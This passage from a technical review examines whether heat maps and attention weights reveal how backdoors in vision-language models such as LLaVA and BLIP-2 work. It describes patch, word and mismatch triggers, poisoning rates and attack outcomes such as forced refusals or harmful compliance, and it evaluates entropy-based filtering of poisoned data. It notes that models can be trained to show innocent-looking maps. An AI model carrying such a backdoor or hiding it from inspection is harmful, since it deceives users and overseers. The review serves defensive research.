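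The diffuse heat over the main objects may have little to do with lost image features. Grad-CAM explains a chosen output, and a refusal doesn't depend on what the photograph shows. If each map was computed from its model's own answer, one map explains a description and the other explains a refusal. *BackdoorVLM* doesn't specify which output score it used. Computing both maps from the probability of the refusal sentence would make the comparison fairer.

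The baseline is also a problem because the benchmark's "clean" model is LLaVA before any fine-tuning. Its CIDEr score for captions is 106.1, while most of the poisoned models score about 126 on untriggered images, so fine-tuning evidently changed how the model writes captions. A model fine-tuned on clean data might show the same diffuse maps.

By default, the benchmark freezes the encoder and tunes the adapter and the language model. The paper doesn't specify whether the mapped models were trained this way. If they were, only Grad-CAM's gradient weights can differ between them. The maps would then show that later parts of the model use the unchanged encoder features differently, but not whether the adapter or the language model overwrites those features.

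### Planting the same behaviour in different components

The encoder's features can change when it is the part being trained. *BackdoorVLM* tested this with an image patch as the trigger and a poisoning rate of 5%, tuning different parts of LLaVA for five attacks. These are the success rates with full tuning of each part:

| Tuned part | Refuse to answer | Add a fixed sentence | Comply with harmful requests | Call a car a banana | Describe the Mona Lisa |
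|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | 99.8% | 86.8% | 97.1% | 41.4% | 85.6% |
| Language model | 99.6% | 91.6% | 97.1% | 64.0% | 45.7% |
| Language model and adapter | 99.3% | 95.5% | 97.1% | 64.8% | 59.5% |
| All parts | 99.9% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 77.1% | 98.4% |

Tuning either the encoder or the language model alone is enough for several behaviours, so a successful refusal doesn't show where the backdoor is. In the last two columns of the table, swapping one word for another works better through the language model, while making the model treat every triggered image as the Mona Lisa works better through the encoder. Small gaps in the table mean little, because another experiment in the same paper, with the same parts tuned and the same poisoning rate, gave 65.4% instead of 59.5% for the Mona Lisa. The encoder's lead on the Mona Lisa is much larger than that difference.

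The Mona Lisa attack through the encoder leaves the weights of the adapter and language model unchanged, so the poisoned encoder must produce features that lead the unmodified language model to describe a different picture. This is strong evidence that the features of triggered images change, but it doesn't establish overwriting, since the original content might survive beside the new signal. A probe for the objects in the original photograph could show whether it does.

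### When a word in the question does the work

A bright patch on a heat map doesn't prove that the patch sets off the backdoor. *BackdoorVLM* also trained models on two-part triggers, such as the noise square in the image together with an unusual word in the question. At a 1% poisoning rate, the word alone made LLaVA refuse in 100% of cases and the square alone in 0%. This may be partly because the square is hard to learn, since it also failed at this rate when models were trained with it as the only trigger.

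The image part of the trigger contributed more when the attack concerned the content of the image. In one attack with an optimised patch, the model called a car a banana in 22.6% of cases with the trigger word alone, 9.7% with the patch alone and 36.4% with both.

The dominance of text also depends on the training data. If every poisoned example contains both parts, the model can learn the easier one and ignore the other. The researchers therefore added examples with only one part and a normal answer. In another attack, which used an optimised patch, this reduced the success rate of the word alone from 100% to 9.3%, while both parts together still reached 98.8%. The attack now needed the patch to succeed reliably, though the patch alone was never enough. The added examples helped far less with the plain noise square in LLaVA, where the word alone still succeeded in 79.1% of cases, against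 81.7% for both parts.

*BackdoorVLM* shows no heat maps for these two-part triggers. A map of the image would leave out the trigger word, which alone is enough to set off the backdoor in many of these models. Removing each part separately and measuring the attack's success rate shows much better what the backdoor depends on.

### Trigger and image content in one map

*TrojVLM* (2024) describes an attack on BLIP-2 that trains only the Q-Former, the attention-based adapter. The trigger is a 20 by 20 pixel square, usually in the upper left corner. The attack aims to make the model insert a target text into an otherwise correct caption or answer when the trigger is present. Lyu's doctoral dissertation, *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2025), presents the same experiments and heat maps.

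The paper calls its pictures attention maps, but they come from Grad-CAM. One set was made by applying Grad-CAM to the encoder's last layer for a single photograph and question. With the trigger present, the backdoored model's map highlights both the square and the regions needed for the answer. Without the trigger, it resembles the clean model's map. The clean model is a better baseline than the one in *BackdoorVLM* because it had already been tuned on the same task and was the starting point for the attack. According to the accompanying description, the clean model's map also comes from the triggered image. If so, the backdoored model's map doesn't highlight the square merely because the square looks odd.

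A second set of heat maps comes from applying Grad-CAM to the Q-Former's last layer and shows four of the 32 output tokens for one image. Token 8 covers a broad area that includes the trigger, while tokens 14, 23 and 29 highlight plates of food. These maps need more caution because resampled tokens are difficult to trace back to image patches, as *Paying More Attention to Image* (2024) points out.

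If poisoning had completely overwritten the image content, the plates should have had no influence on the answer and should have stayed dark. The maps are evidence against that, but the captions are much stronger evidence because they cover whole test sets. The researchers deleted the target text from the captions of triggered images and scored the remainder, a check missing from the experiments with the dog trigger. On Flickr8k, CIDEr was between 114.3 and 116.5, depending on the target text, compared with 113.5 for the clean model on ordinary images. On VQAv2 questions, the score was between 65.4 and 66.2 on triggered images, compared with 66.1 for the clean model. The image content therefore still reaches the output when the backdoor fires.

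As with the dog trigger, the training rewarded this because the poisoned captions still described the picture. Here an additional loss term pushed the model's predictions towards the meaning of the right words. Without that term, CIDEr on triggered images dropped by only 2.3 to 5.9 points, so most of the preservation doesn't depend on it. The experiment shows that a backdoor can leave the image content usable, though attacks with other aims may not.

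In the same comparison, an attack with a blended picture as the trigger had a success rate of 100% and a CIDEr score of only 4.5 on triggered images. The model may have lost the image content, or it may have kept the content but stopped describing it, and caption scores can't distinguish the two. They can't do so for the refusals in *BackdoorVLM* either, because a refusal contains no description to score.

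Captions can also be good despite some overwriting. For example, token 8 could have lost part of its original content if other tokens contain the same information.

### Keeping only the trigger's tokens

*TrojVLM* tests how the target text depends on the trigger's position by setting all image tokens to zero except the 1% that contain the trigger. The researchers report that the attack success rate stays high. In their example, the model writes the target text followed by a caption about a man in a white shirt and black trousers. When they set all the tokens to zero, it writes only the caption. That caption is evidently what the language model produces without any visual information, and the trigger tokens add the target text.

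This partly supports the maps, because the tokens at the bright square are sufficient for the backdoor. They may not be necessary, since the encoder can carry a trace of the trigger to tokens elsewhere in the image. The reverse experiment would set only the trigger's tokens to zero and keep the other 99%. If the target text still appeared, the bright square would be only one of several places where the model can detect the trigger.

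The result doesn't decide between redirected attention and an additive shift, because either would work with the other tokens gone.

### A mismatch between question and image

In *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation*, Zhong, Sun and colleagues (2025) train a model to answer "Bomb" when the question doesn't fit the image. The trigger in this attack, BadSem, is the mismatch, so neither the image nor the question contains it alone. In their example, the photograph shows a cat wearing a tie and the question asks about the colour of the dog's tie.

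In LLaVA, the version based on objects had a success rate of 99.8% on VQAv2. This rate is somewhat inflated because an image counts as a success if any of several substituted words produces the target answer. On questions that matched the image, a version with less poisoned data gave the target answer only 0.06% of the time, so words such as "dog" don't set off the backdoor by themselves.

The model had learned from altered questions, but it also gave the target answer for 89.6% of images when the researchers edited the picture instead. The rate was only 6.1% when the mismatch was in colour. The backdoor apparently depends mainly on whether the object in the image matches the one in the question, rather than on contradictions in general.

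Zhong and colleagues made their maps with *LVLM-Interpret* (2024), an interactive tool that displays the attention from words of the answer to image patches. The tool can also compute relevancy maps, which trace an output back through the language model and the vision encoder and are meant to address some limits of raw attention. BadSem uses attention maps to compare the backdoored LLaVA with a clean fine-tuned control on one photograph and two questions.

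When asked about the cat's tie, both models answer "green". In layers 9 and 13, the backdoored model pays more attention to the cat, while the control focuses mainly on the tie. In deeper layers the two maps are similar. When asked about the dog's tie, the control still answers "green" and the backdoored model answers "Bomb". The backdoored model now pays more attention to the cat in every layer shown, focusing on the head, face and body in layers 9, 11 and 27, the ears in layers 19 and 23, and a foot in layer 32.

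Zhong and colleagues suggest that the model is learning to detect the mismatch through this attention to the animal. The matching question complicates that interpretation because it also draws some extra attention to the cat but doesn't set off the backdoor. A model that checks for mismatches would have to identify the animal every time, so the extra attention could be part of the check. It could also be a side effect of training on poisoned questions about animals, vehicles and food. A control trained on the same questions with normal answers would help distinguish between these explanations.

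### The effect of choosing one head per layer

The maps show the most active attention head in each layer. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so the maps cover at most 32 of its 1,024 heads. Zhong and colleagues don't define "most active", and the most active head in a layer may differ between the two models.

Suppose one head attends to the tie and another to the cat, and that a head's activity is the total attention it gives to the image. In the clean model, the tie head scores 0.30 and the cat head 0.28. In the backdoored model, the tie head still scores 0.30, but the cat head scores 0.31. The most active head is now the cat head, so the selected map switches from the tie to the cat. A reader would see a large redirection of attention, although the cat head's score rose by only 0.03 and neither head changed where it attends.

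Selecting the maximum also makes a layer look more focused than it is. The largest of 32 independent values from a normal distribution is, on average, about two standard deviations above the mean. This affects both models, so it doesn't necessarily create a difference between them, but the chosen maps are not typical of their layers.

Ranking heads by their attention to the image may also favour one type of head. *ACT Now* (2026), a paper on reducing false statements about images, cites research that found specialised heads for visual focus and for locating things precisely. A head that compares the word "dog" with information already gathered about the animal might draw mainly on text tokens, and the ranking would then miss it.

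*Understanding Multimodal LLMs* (2024) calls averaging over all heads a widely used method of visual explanation. Averaging avoids having to select heads, but it can hide small groups of important ones. If one head moves half its attention to the cat, the average over 32 heads changes by only 1.6 percentage points. A better procedure would choose the heads on separate images, follow the same heads in both models and report the results for several hundred photographs.

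### Testing attention to a relation

Even with well-chosen heads, a heat map that highlights the cat can't show the mismatch, because the cat is in the same place for both questions and only the combination of image and question distinguishes a trigger from a normal input. The two questions also differ in a word, so attention could be changing in response to "dog" whether or not the photograph shows one.

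Separating these effects takes photographs of both animals and questions about both. Let $M_{iq}$ be the attention on the animal in photograph $i$ when the question names animal $q$. The effect of the mismatch is

$$D=\frac{M_{\text{cat,dog}}+M_{\text{dog,cat}}}{2}-\frac{M_{\text{cat,cat}}+M_{\text{dog,dog}}}{2}$$

Each photograph and each question appears once on each side of the minus sign, so any constant effect of a photograph or word cancels out. Zhong and colleagues show only the two combinations with the cat photograph. If $D$ were consistently larger in the backdoored model than in the control, attention to the animal would depend on the mismatch itself.

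A value of zero would not rule out the backdoor, because attention to the animal could be the same for every question. The conflict could instead be represented in the content that attention passes on, or in the feed-forward steps that follow, and a map of image regions would not show it. To find it, researchers would have to replace internal vectors from the mismatched question with those from the matching one, layer by layer, and see where the answer changes from "Bomb" to "green".

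## When a heat map or an attention weight explains an output

A heat map of a backdoored model is informative only if the regions it highlights led to the output. Researchers can test this by covering the highlighted region and asking the model again. If this changes the answer more often than covering a random region of the same size does, the output depended on something in the highlighted region. Several groups ran such tests on vision-language models in 2026, and the results depended heavily on how the map was made.

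### Covering what a map highlights

*AnswerMap* (2026) introduces a mapping method and compares it with established ones on Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model. The researchers divided each image into an 8-by-8 grid, greyed out the eight cells where a map was brightest, and counted how many correct answers changed. TextVQA questions are about writing in photographs, and GQA questions are about objects and how they relate.

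| Map | Answers changed, TextVQA | Answers changed, GQA |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, best layer | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Attention, last layer | 18.3% | 4.2% |
| Attention rollout (combines all layers) | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| Relevancy (attention weighted by gradients) | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| Occlusion (covers one cell at a time) | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| *AnswerMap*'s own method | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Random cells | 8.2% | 4.5% |

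Covering the most attended cells changed more than twice as many TextVQA answers as covering random ones, but on GQA it did no better than chance. Relevancy maps did much better on both. Occlusion's strong result is less surprising, because it builds its map by covering cells, much as the test does. The researchers' own method came first on a test they designed, so its lead deserves some caution.

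Attention did better with a larger model in a separate test. The researchers asked each model to point at an object and checked whether the map was brighter there than in a random cell. With attention from the best layer, it was brighter 38% of the time for the 4B model and 63% for the 8B model, compared with 50% by chance.

An attention map can explain an output far better than any of these. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) covers the regions selected by a component trained to find visual evidence. This lowered accuracy on a test of fine detail from 83.8% to 36.5%, while covering the same number of random regions lowered it only to 77.7%.

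Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, studied LLaVA-1.5 and two other models. Covering the 30% of image patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma. Yet the shape of the attention map was almost unrelated to whether the answer was right. Over 3,090 items, correctness correlated at −0.012 with how spread out the attention was and at 0.001 with how many separate bright areas the map had. A diffuse map is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost track of the image. This result doesn't apply directly to the diffuse maps in *BackdoorVLM*, which came from Grad-CAM, but they need a similar test before anyone treats them as evidence of lost features.

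Medical images allow a stricter comparison because radiologists can outline the relevant area. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) compares maps with these outlines and with shifted and random boxes. It also tests the maps by covering 256 patches one at a time. Every vision-language model failed at least one of these tests, whereas classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed them all. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) evaluates eleven methods and finds none consistently faithful. Gradient-weighted attention covered nearly all the relevant areas but also a lot of irrelevant area. A map that broad would usually include a small trigger without singling it out.

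Covering a region has a blind spot, because the rest of the image may contain the same information. *AnswerMap* cites work by Song and colleagues (2026) in which often no single attended region was necessary for the answer. The opposite test adds the brightest pixels to a blank image. *Saliency-R1* (2026) uses both and puts the results on a common scale. If $\ell$ is the log-likelihood of the model's original response, the score for an altered image $x'$ is

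$$s(x')=\frac{\ell(x')-\ell(\text{blank})}{\ell(x)-\ell(\text{blank})}$$

With a good map, the score is low when researchers remove the map's brightest pixels from the image and high when they add those pixels to a blank image. For a trigger blended into the whole picture, the two results could easily conflict, because removing any one part might leave the backdoor working even though a small part alone might be enough to activate it.

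### Different weights, the same prediction

Doubts about attention as an explanation go back to text-only networks. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained networks that read a text in both directions, produced a hidden vector for each word, and combined these vectors with a single layer of attention. The tasks included judging film reviews and detecting diabetes from hospital notes. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of which words matter, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

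They first compared the attention weights with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. For film reviews, the average τ was about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with deletion. For newsgroup posts about sport, it was between 0.05 and 0.14.

Next, they shuffled the attention weights among the words 100 times and left the rest of the network unchanged. In one negative review, the median change in the predicted probability was 0.006. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by at most 0.01. For many texts, they found weights that put nearly all the attention on other words.

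Diabetes was the exception, since moving attention away from evidence of the disease in the notes did change the prediction. Jain and Wallace suggest this is because a few words are enough to indicate the diagnosis. A backdoor trigger is also a small feature that determines the output, so attention may well be more informative about backdoors than about film reviews.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the comparison of attention weights with gradients and deletion but objected to the way Jain and Wallace altered the weights. Jain and Wallace had shuffled or optimised the weights separately for each text, whereas a real network computes them for all texts with the same trained parameters, so there may be no network that would produce the altered weights.

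Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks needed attention. They trained networks with equal weights on every word and compared F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms. F1 barely changed for news articles (0.964 with attention and 0.960 without) but fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes. Where equal weights work just as well, harmless shuffling is weak evidence about attention, so they dropped the two news tasks. They also retrained the networks from eight random starting points. For notes without diabetes, the weights varied a lot between runs, so some of the differences Jain and Wallace found were no larger than ordinary variation.

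In a further test, the attention weights were transferred to a simpler network that processed each word separately. If the weights reflect which words matter, they should help this network too. On the diabetes task, the simple network reached an F1 of 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, and 0.753 with weights from the original network. The three settings ranked in the same order on the other tasks, with smaller gains.

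Finally, they trained complete networks to imitate the original predictions while attending to different words. For diabetes and film reviews, the resulting networks had very different attention weights and F1 scores as high as the originals'. But the simple network performed poorly with the new weights, with an F1 of 0.503 for diabetes and 0.700 for film reviews, where the original weights had given 0.905. On the anaemia task, the new weights worked as well as the originals.

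Both sides were partly right. Trained attention weights contain information about which words matter, but very different weights can accompany the same predictions, so a single map can't establish that its weights produced the output. This also means that developers or attackers can train models to show innocent-looking heat maps.

### How much freedom the weights have in LLaVA

There is a mathematical reason why different weights can give the same output. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) points out that if the weights behind a prediction are not unique, one can't conclude that other weights would have changed it. The size of this freedom is easy to estimate for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Suppose a head changes its weights on the 576 visual tokens by amounts $\Delta_j$. Its output for one word of the question stays exactly the same if

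$$\sum_j \Delta_j = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_j \Delta_j\, v_j = 0$$

The value vectors $v_j$ have 128 numbers each, because the width of 4,096 is split across 32 heads. The conditions are therefore 129 equations in 576 unknowns, which leaves at least 447 independent directions in which the weights can change. Softmax weights are always positive, so a small enough step in any of these directions gives a valid set of weights.

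However, the head's attention weights can't vary freely. For fixed keys, the scores depend on a query of 128 numbers, so changing the query can move the weights in at most 128 directions. In general, these are too few to include any small change that leaves the output unchanged. This is a version of Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection. Poisoning the adapter lets the weights change in more ways because it changes the keys, but it usually changes the values as well.

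### A large weight can make a small contribution

Even weights that are unique can give a misleading picture, because an attention map leaves out the vectors that the weights multiply. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi and colleagues, 2020) measures a token's contribution by the length of its weighted vector. For one head, this is

$$c_{ij}=\lVert a_{ij}\, f(t_j)\rVert,\qquad f(t_j)=t_jW_VW_O$$

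where $W_O$ is the matrix that converts the head's output back to the model's full width.

Suppose a word of the question gives visual token A a weight of 0.6 and token B a weight of 0.1. If A's transformed vector has a length of 0.5 and B's has a length of 8, then

$$c_A=0.6\times 0.5=0.3,\qquad c_B=0.1\times 8=0.8$$

An attention map would show A six times as bright as B, although B adds more than twice as much to the word's vector. If B is the trigger, a poisoned adapter could have produced B's large contribution by lengthening its vector in directions to which $W_V$ is sensitive, while hardly changing attention.

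The length $c_{ij}$ of a contribution is only an upper limit on token $j$'s direct effect at that layer. Let $u$ be a direction of length 1 in which the attacker's output becomes more likely. Token $j$ moves the word's vector in that direction by $a_{ij}\,f(t_j)\cdot u$, which can't exceed $c_{ij}$ and is zero if the contribution is at right angles to $u$. Contributions from different tokens can also cancel out.

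A model's features can change without a visible change in its attention. *STAR* (2026) alters the hidden states of a robot-control model that turns images and instructions into movements. The attention maps from the late layers looked much the same before and after the alteration, and the share of attention on the relevant object hardly changed. If poisoning overwrote or shifted features in a similar way, a normal-looking attention map would not reveal it.

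A model can also attend to the correct region and still describe it wrongly. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) includes such cases, in which the text gives the object a wrong attribute. If a backdoored model attended to a car but answered "banana", its attention would be equally compatible with overwritten features of the car and with intact features that later layers use differently.

Attention still affects the output. *Do MLLMs Really See It* (2026) scaled down the attention to the regions needed for an answer, and accuracy fell. In examples from *Encoded but Unused* (2026), the model's features contained the right evidence but its answer was wrong, and increasing the attention to the object corrected it. These are chosen examples, but they show that a model without a backdoor can fail the way redirected attention would make it fail, with the right content present but given too little weight.

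### What a late position stands for

Heat maps usually show the attention weight on token $j$ at the image patch that token $j$ came from. This is accurate only if the token contains information from that patch alone, but the vision encoder mixes information between patches, and the language model then mixes it further.

Jain and Wallace suspected that attention agreed poorly with gradients because each hidden vector contained information from the whole text. In a simpler network, where each word's vector depended on that word alone, agreement rose from about 0.37 to 0.65 for film reviews and from about 0.1 to 0.65 for newsgroup posts.

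A small example shows how mixing can hide a trigger. Take a trigger patch, a fence patch after it, and a word of the question. In one layer, the fence token gives a weight of 0.8 to the trigger and 0.2 to itself. The layer adds the result to the fence token's existing vector. If both halves count equally, the fence token now consists of

$$0.5\times 1+0.5\times 0.2=0.6\ \text{fence},\qquad 0.5\times 0.8=0.4\ \text{trigger}$$

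In the next layer, the word gives a weight of 0.9 to the fence token and 0.1 to the trigger token. The map for this layer puts almost all the attention on the fence. But the share that goes back to the trigger is

$$0.1+0.9\times 0.4=0.46$$

Attention rollout makes this calculation for all layers. It corrects the position but still treats weights as contributions, which may be one reason it did so poorly in *AnswerMap*'s comparison.

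In LLaVA, how far a trigger's information spreads within the language model depends on where the trigger is. The visual tokens enter row by row from the top, and each can draw only on those before it. A trigger in the top row can therefore affect nearly all visual tokens, while one in the bottom right corner can reach other visual tokens only through the encoder. If a patch trigger appears brighter in late layers when it is at the bottom of the image, this may simply be because its information could spread to fewer visual tokens.

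### Tokens that draw attention in every image

Some bright spots have nothing to do with the question or a trigger. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) found tokens with unusually long vectors in several vision transformers, mostly in plain background areas. The networks used these tokens for internal computation instead of representing the image patches they came from. Training the networks with a few extra empty tokens, called registers, removed the long vectors from the image and made the attention maps smoother. Retraining may not be necessary, since *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) removes the long vectors by editing the neurons that create them.

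A token of this kind could respond to a dog elsewhere in the photograph, so the change in LLaVA's token 137 can't be interpreted without checking whether that token is one. Its vector's length is easy to measure, but whether it counts as an outlier depends on the cut-off. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) counts the 2% of tokens with the longest vectors in each model as outliers. By that rule, about 12 of LLaVA's 576 tokens would be outliers on average even if none were unusual. A plot of all the lengths would show whether the longest vectors form a separate group.

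Language models similarly put a large share of their attention on a few tokens, often the first ones, whatever these contain. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) identified sinks among the visual tokens of multimodal models. These sinks receive high attention but are irrelevant to the text, and the paper proposed moving that attention to the rest of the image.

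Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, examined what turns a visual token into a sink. They counted tokens outside the object in question that received at least 100 times the image's average attention. In seven of ten models, such tokens held between 24% and 81% of the attention within the image. These tokens' keys pointed in nearly the same direction as the key of the main sink in the text. The language model seems to determine whether visual tokens become sinks, since two models with the same vision encoder but different language models had shares of 2% and 24%.

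The researchers then gave eight random image tokens the key of the text sink, and those tokens took 91% to 97% of the attention within the image. With a random key of the same length, they took at most 9%. When the researchers removed the sink direction from the keys of the visual sinks in four models, the attention went back to the text sink, and accuracy changed by at most three percentage points. The visual sinks had held 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the length of the attention output, because their value vectors were short.

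This is a serious problem for attention maps of backdoored models. Poisoning could turn the trigger token's key towards the sink direction, and the trigger would then dominate the map while passing on very little. That change might be a side effect of the backdoor rather than its mechanism. In Gemma-4 models, however, the visual sinks had value vectors of ordinary length, and removing the sinks noticeably changed the output. LLaVA-1.5 was not among the ten models, so the lengths of its trigger tokens' value vectors would have to be measured directly.

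The same experiment shows how scaling can mislead. After the edit, the brightest image token fell on the object in question in 16% to 72% of images, compared with none before. The object had become the brightest only because the sinks received less attention, not because it received more. Many maps also divide by the total attention to the image, so a token with 60% of that total has a weight of 0.12 if the image gets 20% of the word's attention.

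A region's position in the image also affects how much attention it receives. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) analyses attention in four models on 1,800 image-question pairs and finds it concentrated along the image border. It measures concentration by dividing a region's share of attention by its share of image patches, so a value of 1 means no concentration. Many patch triggers, including the usual one in *TrojVLM*, are in a corner, where an attention map could be bright before any poisoning. The right comparison is the same corner in the same images without the trigger, for both the poisoned model and the control.

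### Whether a map depends on the model at all

Some methods produce convincing maps that have little to do with what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests to detect this. One replaces the network's trained weights with random ones and compares the maps before and after. The other trains a second network on the same images with shuffled labels, so that it can't learn the real task. If the maps stay the same, they can't explain what the original network learned.

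Grad-CAM and plain gradients passed, but Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided Backprop produces sharper pictures by changing how gradients pass through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by a Grad-CAM map. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes both as essentially edge detectors. A square of random noise is full of edges, so both methods could highlight it whether or not the model has a backdoor.

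The comparison needs numerical measures as well as visual inspection. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, lists the measures that Adebayo and colleagues used, including the correlation between pixel rankings and an index of structural similarity. For some methods, visual inspection and the rankings led to different conclusions.

Passing the test is only a minimum requirement, because a meaningless pattern that changed whenever the weights changed would also pass. Adebayo and colleagues' results for Grad-CAM also predate models like LLaVA, so they don't automatically cover a version that produces a separate map for each visual token.

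Both tests can be adapted to backdoors. Researchers can swap in the adapter from the clean fine-tuned control instead of random weights, which changes the model much less and addresses the question more directly. They can also replace the shuffled-label test with a model trained on the same triggered images with normal answers, which is also the control needed for the dog trigger.

### What a map needs before it supports a claim about a backdoor

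For a map to count as evidence about a backdoor, a study should meet these conditions:

1. It names the output score, layer, heads and scaling behind the map and keeps them the same for all models.

2. It shows the same triggered images to the poisoned model, the clean fine-tuned control, and a model trained on triggered images with normal answers.

3. It moves a patch trigger around the image, including away from the border, and compares each position with the same position in the untriggered image. For a global trigger, it compares whole maps.

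4. It reports the lengths of the weighted value vectors alongside any attention weights, and how much of the total attention goes to the image.

5. It shows that the method responds to the model's weights, first with randomised weights and then with the control's adapter.

6. It tests the highlighted region against random regions of the same size. With a patch trigger, this has to happen at the level of visual tokens. Covering the patch in the picture removes the trigger itself, so the backdoor would stop whatever the map looked like. Replacing only the tokens at that position shows whether the backdoor needs them.

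7. It gives averages for several hundred images chosen by a fixed rule, and includes triggered images where the attack failed. If the trigger is equally bright in those, its brightness doesn't distinguish success from failure.

A map that meets all seven conditions can show which part of the image or which tokens the attacker's output depends on. To support a claim that the backdoor overwrites features or redirects attention, a study also has to change the features and the attention weights separately, for instance by flattening the attention while leaving the features as they are.

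## Attention concentrating on the trigger, layer by layer

Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*, measured how regularly a backdoored model's attention concentrates on the trigger across about 36,000 training images, which an attention map of one photograph can't show. They fine-tuned two open models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL2.5-8B, with LoRA on four datasets. In each dataset, 10% of the images had a small black square at the centre and the answer "Backdoor Attack!".

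In the example maps for Believe Your Eyes (BYE), attention on a triggered image shifts in certain layers towards the trigger, a square, and away from the objects in the picture. BYE uses this shift, called attention collapse, to find and remove poisoned examples without knowing what the trigger looks like.

### Entropy as a measure of concentration

BYE looks at the position where the model begins its answer. For each layer, it averages the attention weights from that position to the visual tokens over all heads. Let $p_t$ be the share of the image's attention that falls on token $t$. The entropy of these shares is

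$$H=-\sum_{t=1}^{576}p_t\ln p_t$$

Entropy is high when attention is spread out and low when it is concentrated. If all 576 visual tokens in LLaVA receive the same share, $H=\ln 576\approx 6.36$. Now suppose four tokens receive half the attention, 0.125 each, and the other 572 share the rest evenly:

$$H=-4\times 0.125\ln 0.125-0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{572}\approx 1.04+3.52=4.56$$

Four is a realistic number of trigger tokens. The black square's side is one sixteenth of the image's shorter side, or 21 pixels in a square image at LLaVA's resolution. A square of that size at the centre of the image overlaps exactly four patches.

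Entropy doesn't measure where the attention goes. Attention spread evenly over 96 tokens has an entropy of about 4.56, whether those tokens cover a trigger or a dog. A fixed cut-off should therefore work badly, and it did. When Rong and colleagues flagged every image with an entropy below 4.5 in LLaVA, F1 was 72% on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, and 29% on RSVQA, which asks about satellite images.

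BYE averages attention over heads, so a change in one head barely affects a layer's entropy. If 31 of a layer's 32 heads attend evenly to the image and one attends only to the four trigger tokens, the entropy of the average map is still 6.32. A drop to 4.56 would mean much of the layer's attention had moved.

The result also depends on whether the image's attention weights are scaled to add up to 1. Unscaled, they add up to the image's share of all attention, which Zhang and colleagues report rises at the text's expense when a trigger is present. In *EntropyScan*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide each weight by that share to separate the pattern of attention within the image from the amount the image gets. Rong and colleagues describe their distribution as normalised, but their formula doesn't include the division. Their cut-off of 4.5 suggests that they did divide, because unscaled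 weights can reach that entropy only if the image gets about two thirds of all attention.

### Choosing layers and sorting the images

BYE first has to find the layers where entropy distinguishes the two kinds of image. For each layer, it fits a Gaussian mixture model to the entropies of all training images, describing them as a blend of two bell curves. It then measures how far apart the curves are:

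$$\mathrm{BSI}=\frac{|\mu_1-\mu_2|}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the centres of the curves, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are their standard deviations. BYE keeps a layer if this index is at least 2. Curves centred at 5.6 and 4.6, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4, would just qualify.

The method then averages each image's entropy over the selected layers and fits a second two-curve mixture to the averages. It discards the images in the group with lower entropy, and the researchers fine-tune the model again on the rest.

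| Model and dataset | Precision | Recall | ASR before filtering | ASR after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, ScienceQA | 98.82% | 94.69% | 97.32% | 0.05% |
| LLaVA, IconQA | 99.87% | 86.40% | 87.85% | 0.00% |
| LLaVA, Flickr30k | 95.82% | 80.30% | 82.80% | 1.40% |
| LLaVA, RSVQA | 99.80% | 99.40% | 99.90% | 0.00% |
| InternVL, ScienceQA | 92.40% | 97.91% | 97.12% | 8.97% |
| InternVL, IconQA | 98.91% | 91.00% | 92.13% | 6.87% |
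| InternVL, Flickr30k | 95.74% | 82.00% | 76.60% | 12.40% |
| InternVL, RSVQA | 99.11% | 99.80% | 99.76% | 7.18% |

Precision is the share of discarded images that were poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned images that the filter discarded. Entropy is a strong signal of poisoning in these models.

The results depend heavily on which layers are included. With every layer included, precision for LLaVA on ScienceQA fell from 98.8% to 48.1%. With a minimum index of 3, no layer qualified. Attention therefore concentrates on the trigger in only some layers of the language model.

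In seven of the eight rows, recall is within three percentage points of the original attack success rate. This would be expected if attention collapsed mainly in images where the backdoor fires. The comparison is indirect because recall comes from training images and the success rate from test images. Researchers could easily test the explanation by comparing attention entropy between triggered images where the attack worked and those where it failed. Even a perfect match would not show whether the concentration causes the output. For example, a black square on a dark background might attract little attention and also fail to set off the backdoor because it is hard to see.

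The trigger's position doesn't explain the signal, because recall for LLaVA on ScienceQA was still 93.1% when the researchers put the square at a random place in each image. With several squares at fixed points across the image, recall was 88.6%, but precision fell to 78.8%. Without a clean fine-tuned model as a control, it isn't clear how much attention a black square would attract even in a model with no backdoor.

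### Triggers spread over the whole image

A trigger that covers the whole picture gives attention no small region to settle on. Liu, Fang and Cong (2026), in *TCAP*, work out how this changes the limits on entropy. Suppose the image receives a share $\alpha$ of all attention, and all of that falls on the $n$ tokens that contain the trigger. The entropy of the raw weights then can't exceed

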